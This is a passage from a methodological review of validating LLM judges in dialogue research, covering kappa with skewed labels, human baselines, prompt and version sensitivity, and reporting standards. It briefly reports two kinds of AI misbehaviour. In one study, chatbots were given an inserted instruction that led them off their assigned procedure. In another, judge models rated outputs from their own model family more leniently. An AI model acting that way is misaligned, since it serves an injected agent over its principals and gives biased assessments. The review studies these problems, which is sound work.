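| Changing the subject | 89.5% | 0.457 | 1 of 3 | 16 of 16 |
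| Enthusiastic validation | 94.7% | 0 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 1 |
| Sycophancy | 94.7% | 0.642 | 17 of 18 | 1 of 1 |
| New evidence | 84.2% | −0.075 | 16 of 17 | 0 of 2 |

Agreement is 89.5% for each of three codes, but for one of them, changing the subject, the judge missed two of the three transcripts in which the first researcher saw the chatbot do it. That would be a serious problem for a study of how often chatbots dodge arguments. But the second researcher found only one such transcript, and the judge's labels matched that researcher's on all 19. With so few cases, whether the judge failed depends on which researcher was right about two transcripts.

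The judge made one mistake on each of the validation and sycophancy codes, but the kappas were 0 and 0.642. The validation mistake was on the only transcript where the technique was absent, which is enough to bring kappa down to zero.

The judge agreed with the human raters on 140 of 152 labels across all eight codes, an average of 92.1%. A rule that always gave each code its more common label would have matched 138. Using information about which label is more common gives the rule an advantage, but the comparison shows that the average is weak evidence of how well the judge rates utterances.

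#### Other corrections

Frantzi and colleagues recognised that kappa is unreliable when labels are skewed, so they also reported a version called PABAK. With two labels, PABAK equals $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is the proportion of labels on which the raters agree. This is percentage agreement on a different scale, so it too can be high when a judge gives every transcript the same label. For example, the judge marked validation as present in every transcript, and PABAK was still 0.895.

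Gwet's AC1, another alternative, assumes that raters rarely agree by chance when nearly all the labels are the same, so it would give the judge about 0.88 for leading questions. In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) chose AC1 over kappa because they expected skewed labels. They generated conversations in which a chatbot follows a procedure, such as booking a flight, and partway through gave the chatbot an extra instruction that made it depart from the procedure. People then read the instruction and said whether the chatbot had carried it out. These raters agreed with each other 83% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.69.

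A better correction is to include enough cases of both kinds in the sample. Burdisso and colleagues did this with foils, descriptions of instructions that the chatbot never received. People confirmed 91% of the real instructions. They confirmed only 8% of the foils when the chatbot had followed its procedure throughout, but 45% when a different instruction had led it off course. So human labels can also be wrong in a predictable direction, and a judge that matched them perfectly would repeat the error.

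Kappa also depends on the base rate, the share of lines in which the construct is truly present. A judge that correctly labels 90% of sceptical lines and 90% of the others has a kappa of 0.80 if half the lines are sceptical. If only 5% are, its kappa falls to 0.43, although it is just as accurate on each kind of line. This makes it risky to compare kappas across studies, or to say that a judge detects empathy better than manipulation because its kappa for empathy is higher.

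### The human baseline

Whether a kappa of 0.4 between a judge and people is good depends partly on the human baseline, which is how well people agree with each other.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 37 professional raters to check for human-like behaviours in 924 chatbot messages, with three raters per message. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.101 for explicit references to a human–AI relationship to 0.616 for claims of a personal history. Even the highest value is below 0.67, a common minimum for drawing tentative conclusions.

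A low alpha can have different causes. Raters agreed 95.57% of the time on references to a human–AI relationship, but the behaviour was so rare that they would have agreed almost as often by chance. Alpha was nearly as low for empathy, at 0.111, but there the raters agreed only 55.57% of the time because they disagreed about what counts as empathy.

Ibrahim and colleagues picked one of each message's three raters at random and compared the judges with that person. For the human baseline, they compared the other two raters with each other. The judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed among themselves, and sometimes more often. One exception was GPT-4 Turbo, which fell below the baseline when rating whether messages validated the user's feelings.

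This comparison used raw agreement. When a behaviour is rare, most of that agreement comes from messages where it is plainly absent. The researchers therefore also calculated precision, the share of a judge's labels that match the majority of raters. They calculated it separately for "yes" and "no" labels, then averaged the two, weighting each by how common the label was. The combined judges scored above 0.85 on eight of the 13 behaviours but only 0.64 on empathy. Some of that shortfall must come from the human labels, given how often the raters disagreed.

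The raters' instructions also included an example of a message that showed four of the behaviours, while the judges' instructions included only negative examples. Some disagreements may therefore reflect this difference rather than anyone's ability to follow the instructions.

#### When judges agree more than people do

In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) trained chatbot counsellors to respond to clients who argue against changing. They scored replies from 0 to 3 on "goal persistence", which means keeping the conversation on the change the client came to discuss. Two LLM judges from different model families reached a weighted kappa of 0.728 with each other on 491 replies. Three people with two years of counselling training averaged 0.13 on 96 replies. Because the samples differ, the size of the gap is only approximate.

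The average agreement of 0.13 combines two coders who agreed with each other at 0.65 and a third whose agreement with them was −0.18 and −0.08. The third coder gave high scores to pushy replies, which Chen and colleagues interpret as confusing persistence with pushiness. But the judge's prompt allows full marks for persistence even when a reply lectures the client, so it isn't obvious that this coder was wrong.

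The judge's scores agreed with the median of the three coders' scores at 0.38. This is higher than the human agreement figure of 0.13 but lower than the 0.65 between the two coders who agreed most. The judge's agreement with those two coders was only 0.31 and 0.42. The 0.65 isn't a fair baseline either, because picking the best pair after seeing the results overstates human agreement. With only three coders, one person's reading of the scale can determine whether the judge appears to beat the humans.

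Some of the judges' agreement came from a change to their prompt. The original prompt gave a weighted kappa of about 0.45 on a different set of replies. The revised prompt allowed a score of 2 or more only if the judge could quote words that continued the change topic, so both judges had the same thing to look for. The coders used a plain-language version of the scale, which has no such rule in its published form.

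#### Why beating the baseline doesn't prove that a judge is right

Suppose three people code the Mill Street meeting, using a codebook that says grumbling about the cost doesn't count as scepticism about the plan. Two of them forget this and count it anyway, so only one of the three pairs of coders agrees on the grumbling lines. A judge that makes the same mistake agrees with two of the three coders. It therefore beats the human baseline on these lines, even though it gets every one of them wrong.

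The judge does well here because it consistently applies the more popular reading of "sceptical". A second judge would probably make the same mistake if its training had led it to a similar reading, so high agreement between the judges wouldn't reveal it.

If a judge agrees with human coders more than they agree with each other, that is better evidence of its accuracy when the coders' errors are careless slips, such as misreading a word. Coders rarely slip on the same lines, so the judge is probably making fewer mistakes than they are. Researchers can check whether the errors are slips by asking the coders to recheck the disputed lines.

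#### A strong result for role-keeping

Kim and colleagues report one of the better recent results, from a check of their judge's ratings of whether voice models stay in role. Five experts watched 100 of the conversations and rated 140 speakers. The judge, Claude Opus 5, matched the majority of the experts on 89.3% of the speakers, and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, matched on 85.0%.

Skewed labels can't explain the 89.3% agreement. Across the full benchmark, the models stayed in role roughly 60% of the time, so a judge that always answered "in role" would have agreed with the experts far less often. If the experts and the judge both rated about 60% of the speakers as in role, the agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78.

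The experts agreed with one another 77% to 88% of the time, but this doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert, because the judge was compared with the experts' majority vote and the experts were compared with one another. A majority vote cancels out many individual mistakes, so it is easier to match than a single expert. If each expert were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, any two would agree on 82% of the speakers, while a sixth equally good expert would match the majority of the five on 89.3%. The result is therefore consistent with a judge that is about as good as one expert.

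The result applies to whole conversations lasting about a minute. A speaker who says one thing out of character can still get "partly" or even "yes", so the study doesn't show how well the judge would rate individual lines.

### A validation with conflicting numbers

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared their judge with 30 human raters before using its ratings as a training reward. The human raters scored snippets of dialogue from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent). The judge gave only yes/no answers, so the researchers counted human scores of 4 to 6 as consistent and 1 to 3 as inconsistent.

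Cutting the scale in two loses information, because ratings of 3 and 4 count as a complete disagreement while ratings of 4 and 6 count as a perfect match. If many snippets were borderline, the cut could make the human raters look less consistent than they were and so lower the baseline the judge had to beat.

A more basic problem is that the first version of the paper reports two sets of averages:

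| | In the tables | In the text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with people, agreement | 80.03% | 76.73% |
| Judge with people, Fleiss' kappa | 0.552 | 0.400 |
| People with each other, agreement | 72.91% | 69.16% |
| People with each other, Fleiss' kappa | 0.303 | 0.063 |

The paper doesn't explain the difference. The text's average kappas for the student conversations (0.62) and the therapy conversations (0.52) do match the table. An overall average of 0.400 would require a kappa of about 0.06 for open conversation, but the table's values for it average 0.49. The text's overall figures may be left over from an earlier analysis.

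For one metric in open conversation, the tables list a Fleiss' kappa of 0.504 but only 49.60% agreement between the judge and human raters. With two labels, Fleiss' kappa assumes chance agreement of at least 50%, so a kappa of 0.504 requires at least 75% agreement. Either the two numbers come from different comparisons or one of them is wrong.

In both sets of averages, the judge agrees with people more than people agree with each other, so the paper's main conclusion from the comparison holds. But if the correct human kappa is 0.063 rather than 0.303, people barely agree more than chance, and matching their labels would be very weak evidence that the judge is right. A kappa of 0.303 would mean that people share some idea of what consistency means.

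Abdulhai and colleagues chose prompt-to-line consistency as their training reward partly because, they said, it matched human intuition most reliably. In the tables, however, its average kappa is 0.55, lower than the 0.62 for line-to-line consistency, which compares each line with the speaker's earlier lines. They also cited the amount of computation required, a reason that doesn't depend on these figures.

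### How a study's design can raise agreement

#### Merging labels

*NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots respond with the right kind of conversational move, such as wrapping up when a user says "Got it". A judge labels the move, and a fixed rule then decides whether that label is acceptable. To validate the judge, the researchers had one person label 60 responses. The person and the judge chose the same label for 78.3% of them (kappa 0.749). After the researchers converted the labels into pass or fail, agreement rose to 95.0% (kappa 0.899).

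So 10 of the 13 disagreements disappeared. If a user says "I don't understand", for example, a chatbot can pass if it rephrases its last message, defines a word in it or gives an example. Two raters can disagree about which of these it did and still agree that it passed.

Merging is legitimate here because the benchmark's score uses only the pass/fail results. But the 0.899 would be misleading as evidence of how often chatbots rephrase and how often they define. The sample is also small, and it relies on one person's judgement, so there is no baseline for agreement between humans.

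Burdisso and colleagues saw a similar effect when people judged whether a chatbot had carried out an instruction. Agreement was 68% when the possible answers were "yes", "partly" and "no", and 83% after the researchers merged "yes" and "partly".

In the Mill Street example, the judge and the human coders disagreed only about the shopkeepers line, which the judge labelled neutral and the coders labelled a contradiction. Agreement rises to 100% if the study counts only lines that express scepticism, because neutral and contradiction both become "no", but the disagreement remains if the study counts every line that doesn't contradict the instruction. Researchers should therefore merge labels for the validation in the same way they merge them for the score.

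#### Testing only easy cases

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when a model first develops internal patterns that correspond to traits such as evil or humour. A judge scored each piece of text from 0 to 100 for a trait. Two people compared pairs of texts and agreed with the judge on 109 of 120 pairs and 173 of 190 pairs, both 91%.

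In every pair, the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70, so the test shows only that people usually agree with the judge when its scores are far apart. Even on these easy pairs, agreement on humour was only 86% to 87%, and guessing would give 50%.

The study also depends on less extreme scores. When extracting the patterns, Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept only texts that scored above 50 for the trait. This test doesn't show whether people would agree that a text scoring 55 expresses the trait and one scoring 45 doesn't.

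Agreement can be lower when researchers don't deliberately choose pairs that are far apart. In a separate test by Chen and colleagues, coders compared pairs of counsellor replies. Excluding ties, the coders' majority choice matched the judge's in 76% of cases for goal persistence and 71% for respecting the client's position. The tasks differ too much to compare these figures directly with the 91%, but a sample of ordinary cases gives a more realistic estimate of how well a judge will do on the rest of the data.

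### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a judge is good enough to replace a human coder, which a kappa doesn't show. The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same kind of sample as the judge.

The test leaves out one coder at a time and compares how well the judge and that coder match the remaining coders. Suppose Ana and Ben label the shopkeepers line a contradiction, Cara labels it neutral, and the judge labels it a contradiction. With Cara left out, the judge matches both remaining coders and Cara matches neither, so the judge wins. With Ana left out, the judge and Ana both match Ben but not Cara, so they tie.

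For coder $j$, let $\rho_j^{\text{judge}}$ be the share of lines on which the judge does at least as well as the coder, and $\rho_j^{\text{coder}}$ the share on which the coder does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge passes against that coder if there is statistically significant evidence that

$$\rho_j^{\text{judge}} > \rho_j^{\text{coder}} - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ is how much worse than a human coder the judge can be and still be worth using, because it is cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the coders are experts, whose time is expensive, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. If the judge passes against at least half the coders, the researcher can justify using it in their place.

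The choice of margin can determine whether the judge passes. Suppose the judge and Cara tie on 80 of 100 lines, the judge wins on 8 and Cara wins on 12. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 0.88 and Cara's is 0.92, so the judge is worse by 0.04. The judge passes with a margin of 0.2 but fails with a margin of 0.1, because 100 lines aren't enough to rule out a true difference of 0.1. Researchers should therefore choose the margin before they see the results.

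Rare constructs are a problem for this test too, because a judge can pass without ever detecting them. If 50 of 1,000 lines are manipulative and three coders label every line correctly, a judge that always answers "no" ties with each coder on 950 lines and loses on 50. It is worse by only 0.05, so it passes with either margin. To prevent this, a researcher can give the rare label more weight or run the test on a sample with many more manipulative lines.

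The test also uses the other coders' ratings as its standard. In the example about grumbling, the judge would score higher than the one coder who had remembered the codebook. Passing shows that a judge can replace this group of coders, but the judge may share any misunderstanding that most of them have.

### Lines with more than one defensible label

Most validations assume that each line has one correct label and that a majority vote will find it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a reasonable person could accept several labels for the same line.

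Suppose ten people label the shopkeepers line under the original codebook, which has no rule about rejecting a single objection. Six choose contradiction and four choose neutral. There are at least two ways this could come about:

- All ten think that both labels are defensible, and each picks one because the form allows only one.
- Six think that only contradiction is right, and four think that only neutral is right.

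If the judge answers "neutral", a comparison with the majority marks it as wrong in both cases, even though everybody accepts that label in one case and six people reject it in the other. Because the votes are identical, no agreement formula calculated from them can distinguish the two cases.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for a response set, meaning every label they consider reasonable. The researcher can then compare the share of people who accept each label with the labels the judge accepts. This matters most when people and the judge choose differently between labels that seem equally reasonable. For example, if people torn between contradiction and neutral tended to pick contradiction while the judge tended to pick neutral, they would often seem to disagree even if they considered the same labels reasonable.

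In experiments on 11 rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating with single labels could lead researchers to choose a judge that performed up to about 30% worse than the one they would have chosen using response sets.

Response sets take longer to collect, and they shouldn't replace a precise codebook. For the shopkeepers line, adding a rule about rejected objections was better than accepting both labels, because the judge can also use the rule to choose a label. But some lines will remain ambiguous under any reasonable rule. If a speaker says "Well, that's certainly a plan", the transcript may not show whether they are being polite or scathing.

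For these lines, a researcher can calculate the score under each defensible label. If the label for the shopkeepers line had stayed undecided, the Mill Street speaker would have scored 0.6 or 0.8 for avoiding contradictions, and the researcher could have reported both scores.

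## What changes the rating when the dialogue stays the same?

Suppose the Mill Street researcher has a judge rate 100 lines from the meeting, then rewords the construct prompt and has the judge rate the same lines again. Nine labels change from "no" to "yes" and three change from "yes" to "no". The change rate, which is the share of labels that differ between the two wordings, is 12%. The share of lines rated sceptical, which is what the study measures, rises by only 6 percentage points, because the three changes to "no" offset three of the changes to "yes".

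The same comparison works for any part of the instrument, as long as only one part changes at a time. It needs a baseline, because some labels change even when every part stays the same. If rerunning the original prompt changes 10 of the 100 labels and rewording it changes 12, that is weak evidence that the wording matters.

### Running the same prompt again

A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A temperature of zero makes the output nearly repeatable, but small differences in how the provider's computers process a request can still change it.

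Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for the same question. The median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, so verdicts on most questions were stable and a few were close to evenly split. The test was hard because the two answers were about equally good. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the changes in verdict may be due to order instead of chance.

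Scores can also change when the same judge rates the same dialogue again. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that on one set of chatbot answers, agreement among three identical runs of the same judge was only 0.27 to 0.56 (Krippendorff's alpha), depending on the model.

Averages over many items vary much less. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times. The confidence intervals for the average scores were narrow compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as wide as the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

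The arithmetic is similar for dialogue. If line $t$ has a probability $p_t$ of passing in any one run, and the lines vary independently, the standard deviation of a speaker's score between runs is

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(1-p_t)}$$

If each line independently has a 14% chance of getting its less common label, the share of lines rated as reflecting the instruction has a standard deviation across reruns of about 0.16 for a speaker with 5 lines and 0.02 for a group with 200. Rerun noise can therefore make a comparison between two speakers unreliable, but it barely affects one between two large groups.

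### Rewording the prompt and adding detail

Yagubyan also wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tried both on ten questions. The majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. Each majority came from 20 runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain all of these changes, but the sample is small.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark school essays in Portuguese and 11 of them mark essays in English. Part of the test was then repeated with a paraphrased marking guide to see whether the judges kept the same order from strictest to most lenient. In Portuguese they mostly did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89, meaning about 95% of pairs of judges stayed in the same order. In English, tau was 0.56, or about 78% of pairs, so a paraphrase that is harmless in one study may still change the results of another.

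Adding detail to a prompt might seem a safer change, since it gives the judge more to work with. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested this on eight datasets with 34 criteria, such as fluency, empathy and logical correctness. One prompt asked only about quality, a second named the criterion, and a third also defined it and described what each score meant. They then correlated the judges' scores with human ones:

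| Judge | Quality only | Criterion named | Criterion defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Giving GPT-4 Turbo a criterion's definition as well as its name brought almost no improvement. Murugadoss and colleagues found an overall gain of at most 4% from detailed criteria, although two of the smaller models gained more and Phi-3 did worse. Definitions helped most with criteria about how engaging a text is, such as empathy and surprise.

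They also measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a model, without prompting the model for a rating. On criteria about writing quality, perplexity correlated with human scores at 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompted judges. So a judge can match people fairly well on such criteria just by favouring text that resembles its training data.

These models are from 2024 or earlier, and definitions sometimes matter more. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort news reports using either a list of category names or the full codebook with its definitions. For political violence in Pakistan, the codebook raised Llama 3.3 70B's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, from 0.591 to 0.704. For protests in the United States, it lowered the score from 0.664 to 0.652. A likely reason is that the protest categories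 have self-explanatory names, such as "rally" and "march", while the violence categories depend partly on who attacked whom.

A definition is therefore likely to matter most when a dialogue study uses a word in an unusual sense. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) cites earlier work on political concepts in which supplying a codebook instead of only a label also made a material difference.

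### Does the judge apply the supplied definition?

A definition may help so little because the judge already uses the word the way the researcher defines it, or because the judge largely disregards the definition and relies on the meaning it learned in training. When the two meanings coincide, both explanations predict the same labels, so agreement with human coders can't distinguish them. Researchers can distinguish them by changing the definition and checking whether the labels change.

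Mishra and colleagues did this by swapping definitions between categories, so that, for example, the definition of a march might appear under the name "rally". If the judge follows the definitions, its labels should swap too. With Mistral-7B, they mostly didn't:

| Reports about | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Chose another label |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% |
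| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% |
| Party policies | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |

The remaining replies were invalid. Further training on human-labelled examples made the model more accurate on the ordinary task, but also made it keep the original labels more often. Higher accuracy therefore did not show that the model was following the codebook more closely.

Mistral-7B is small and old, and the swap is a strange request. A human coder who read that a "rally" is a procession through the streets might assume it was a misprint. Most dialogue researchers need something more modest, which is for the judge to move the boundary of a category when they change a rule. The Mill Street researcher could test for that as follows:

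1. Write two definitions of scepticism that differ in one rule. In the first, grumbling about the cost counts as scepticism, and in the second it doesn't.
2. Collect some lines that grumble only about the cost, such as "And who's paying for all these bollards?", and some lines that the rule doesn't affect.
3. Have the judge rate every line under both definitions, several times each.
4. Among the grumbling lines, calculate the share that change from "yes" to "no". Among the others, check that no more labels change than in ordinary reruns.

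Suppose the judge passes 36 of 40 grumbling lines under the first definition and 30 of those 36 under the second, with no new passes. Only 6 of the 40 labels (15%) changed with the definition. The researcher could then repeat the test with a meaningless name, such as "category K", in place of "scepticism". If many more labels change, the word itself was probably interfering with how the judge applied the definitions.

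Trained coders should take the test too. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a judge can differ from the reference labels because it fails to apply a clear rule or because the codebook never states the rule clearly. If the coders also pass most of the grumbling lines under the second definition, the researcher should rewrite the definition before attributing the disagreement to the judge.

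### Changing the order of the reason and the label

A researcher can measure the effect of order by asking for the reason first in one set of runs and the label first in another. The researcher then compares how often the label changes between the two sets with how often it changes when the same prompt is rerun. In a related test, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation altogether and found that judges became less consistent on both easy and hard comparisons.

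Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, looked at the shortcut of taking a model's verdict from its probabilities for the first word instead of letting it write a reply. When they let the models continue, up to 5.5% of replies opened with one verdict and ended with the other.

A bigger problem was that some judges didn't open with a verdict. This happened on 12% to 49% of comparisons for three Qwen3 models, but on under 3% for two others. Forcing a verdict in these cases mostly returned whichever answer came first, so 89.7% of the forced verdicts flipped when the answers swapped places, compared with 47.5% of verdicts given after a full reply.

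When a model rates a single line yes or no, it isn't comparing answers, so their order can't affect the rating. But if its most likely reply starts with other words, such as "The speaker seems...", its probabilities for "yes" and "no" may be as arbitrary as a preference based on order. Anyone who calculates a graded score from those probabilities should check how often the model's reply starts with "yes" or "no".

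### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

A judge can give the same label every time but give different reasons for it. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) measured the consistency of labels and reasons separately in two simulated workplace applications. One turned a manager's notes into a performance review, and the other turned an employee's history and goals into a "career vision statement".

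Four models, ranging from a small version of DeepSeek R1 to Llama 3.1 405B, wrote 320 of these texts from invented employee profiles. The same models then judged every text 90 times at a temperature of zero, answering yes/no questions about whether it followed its instructions and justifying each answer. Some questions were objective, such as whether a review had at most 200 words, and others were subjective, such as whether its tone was constructive.

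Verdict stability is the share of runs that give the same answer. To measure the stability of the reasons, a program extracted the core of each justification, such as a number or a quotation, and grouped those with nearly the same meaning. The score is the share of runs in the largest group:

$$R_{\text{stab}} = 100 \times \frac{|C_{\text{dominant}}|}{N}$$

Here $|C_{\text{dominant}}|$ is the number of runs in that group and $N$ is the total number of runs.

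The verdicts were almost perfectly stable, with average agreement of 99.88% and 99.30% on the objective questions in the two applications, and 99.98% and 99.99% on the subjective ones. The reasons varied far more:

| Question | Application | Stability of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text at most 200 words long? | Performance review | 19.4% |
| Is the statement within its word limit? | Career statement | 29.8% |
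| Does the vision feel action-oriented? | Career statement | 35.2% |
| Does it demonstrate empathy? | Career statement | 53.2% |
| Is the tone constructive? | Performance review | 70.9% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | Career statement | 83.3% |
| Are there at least two project examples? | Performance review | 95.9% |

The clearest failure is in word counts. When asked whether an utterance is under 200 words, a judge might count 185 in one run and 192 in the next, and answer "yes" both times. At least one count is wrong, although the verdict may be right. If the true length were 198, similar errors could change the verdict, so unstable reasons on easy cases can be a sign of unreliable verdicts on harder ones.

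Unstable reasons on the subjective questions are less worrying. The model might cite "transform" as an action-oriented word in one run and "lead" in another, and both could be good evidence. Shergadwala's measure counts this difference as instability, just as it counts a contradiction. The measure also doesn't show whether the verdicts were correct, because the study had no correct answers to compare them with.

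Suppose the judge labels the Mill Street speaker's sarcastic line as sceptical in every run. If some explanations cite the word "brilliant" and others cite the traffic jams, they are compatible. But an explanation that the speaker welcomes the plan contradicts the label, so the researcher can't treat the explanations as a record of how the judge reached the label. A researcher who reads only one explanation per line would probably miss this, so it is better to read several for a sample of lines and look for contradictions among them.

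### Changing the judge model or its version

In Sunkavalli's study, 12 judges marked the same 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge's scores averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest judge's averaged 189 below. Yet every judge's scores had a correlation with the human scores of between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation depends on how a judge scores the essays relative to each other, so it doesn't show whether the judge is too strict with all of them.

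A judge's strictness matters as soon as a researcher applies a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, one strict judge failed essays that the human scores passed in 56% of the whole set. A strict judge could likewise lower the scepticism score in a dialogue study that passes lines at 7 out of 10, even if the judge ranked every line correctly.

A new version of the same model can be as big a change as a different model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges:

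| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Newer versions didn't always agree more closely with the human scores, and Sonnet 4.6 agreed less than Sonnet 4.5 did. A study that scored its first wave of essays with Sonnet 4.5 and its second with Sonnet 4.6 would have found a false 133-point drop in quality.

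An update can also make a judge worse at distinguishing items. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that after a switch from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

Researchers can detect many of these shifts by having both versions rate a fixed set of items. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while detecting the smallest took about 100. Yes/no ratings would probably require a larger set, because each label carries less information than a score out of 1,000.

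### When the judge and the speaker come from the same family

A judge may be too generous to text from its own model or from a related one. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied this with yes/no criteria, which are close to the ratings in dialogue studies. They looked at replies that failed a criterion and calculated how often the judge wrongly passed them:

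$$\text{Ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that the judge passes}}$$

A judge that is equally lenient with every model gets a ratio of 1. On instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically clear for only two. On coding problems, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. GPT-5 made few mistakes on these problems, which makes a large ratio easier to reach. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing code may also misunderstand it when checking the code.

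The results on medical conversations were mixed. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54, while Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71, which means Llama rated its own replies more harshly. Because there were no definitive answers, Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models as the standard. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, also found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient when judging models from their own families.

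In a dialogue study, the judge and the speaker may also interpret the trait being rated in the same way. If both treat polite hedging as scepticism, the speaker will hedge politely and the judge will pass it, even if no one at a real meeting would call it sceptical. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, so using another company's model as the judge may not remove the problem.

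A researcher can estimate the bias by crossing two speakers with two judges. Suppose the shares of lines that pass are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Speaker from family A | Speaker from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 70% | 60% |
| Judge from family B | 55% | 65% |

Judge A rates speaker A 10 points above speaker B, and judge B rates speaker A 10 points below speaker B. This 20-point gap suggests that the judges add an average of 10 points for the speaker from their own family. General strictness and real differences between the speakers cancel out in this calculation. If both experimental conditions use the same speaker model, much of the bias may cancel out too, but a comparison between speakers from different families needs this check. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, combining judges from several families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

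### Choosing the instrument after seeing the results

Suppose the Mill Street researcher hopes to show that the sceptical instruction worked. They try three judges, three wordings of the prompt and two rules for neutral lines, which makes 18 possible analyses. One shows a significant difference, and the researcher reports only that one. Each choice in that analysis is easy to defend, and a reader cannot know about the other 17.

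In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt could change a study's conclusion. They used 18 models and at least five prompts per task to label texts for 37 social science tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos were more right-wing than another's. In 94.4% of cases where human labels showed no significant difference between the groups, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

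Part of this comes from the number of attempts. If 90 combinations each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, there would be about a 99% chance of getting at least one. The combinations aren't independent, because all the models label the same texts. But limiting the choice to the seven best models still left false positives possible in 69.7% of cases, so using a good model doesn't rule out the problem.

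Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models, prompts and settings in advance and reporting the results of every registered combination. For a dialogue study, the plan should also fix the number of runs, the cut-off and the rule for neutral lines. The researcher can still improve the prompt first, using separate dialogue lines that are excluded from the result. The plan also needs to cover what happens if the judge becomes unavailable. Sunkavalli had ruled out substitutes for the judges in the version comparisons, so when the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 partway through, the study continued without it.

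Registering a plan stops researchers from choosing a judge by its results. A registered judge can still be inaccurate, for example because its prompt contains a bad definition. Registering two or three reasonable judges and reporting the results from all of them would at least show whether the conclusion depends on which judge is used.

### What a study has to report

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose a standard form for documenting LLM judges. It has 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context of the evaluation, its criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the validation. They based it on a review of the literature and haven't tested whether filling it in improves studies. For someone trying to reproduce a set of ratings, these are the most useful parts:

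| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| Judge | Model family, exact version, size, date of access, temperature and other settings, and the reason for choosing it |
| Prompt | The full text, including definitions, examples and output format |
| Score | How replies become labels and how labels become the final score |
| Trial phase | Every model, prompt and setting tried, the results, and the reason for stopping |
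| Validation | The human labels or other standards used, with results for each category as well as overall |

Writing only "We used ChatGPT" doesn't identify the model, because the name covers many versions. Chehbouni and colleagues also ask whether the model is proprietary and, if so, whether the researchers offer an open alternative, since a company can change or withdraw its model without notice.

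A dialogue study should also report how the researchers divided the conversation into lines, how much context the judge received, how many times it rated each line, and how they handled unreadable replies. Where privacy allows, they should publish the judge's raw replies. If the model becomes unavailable, nobody can rerun it, but other researchers can still use those replies to recalculate the score, try another rule for neutral lines, or have people check the labels.

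## What evidence shows that the ratings track the intended construct?

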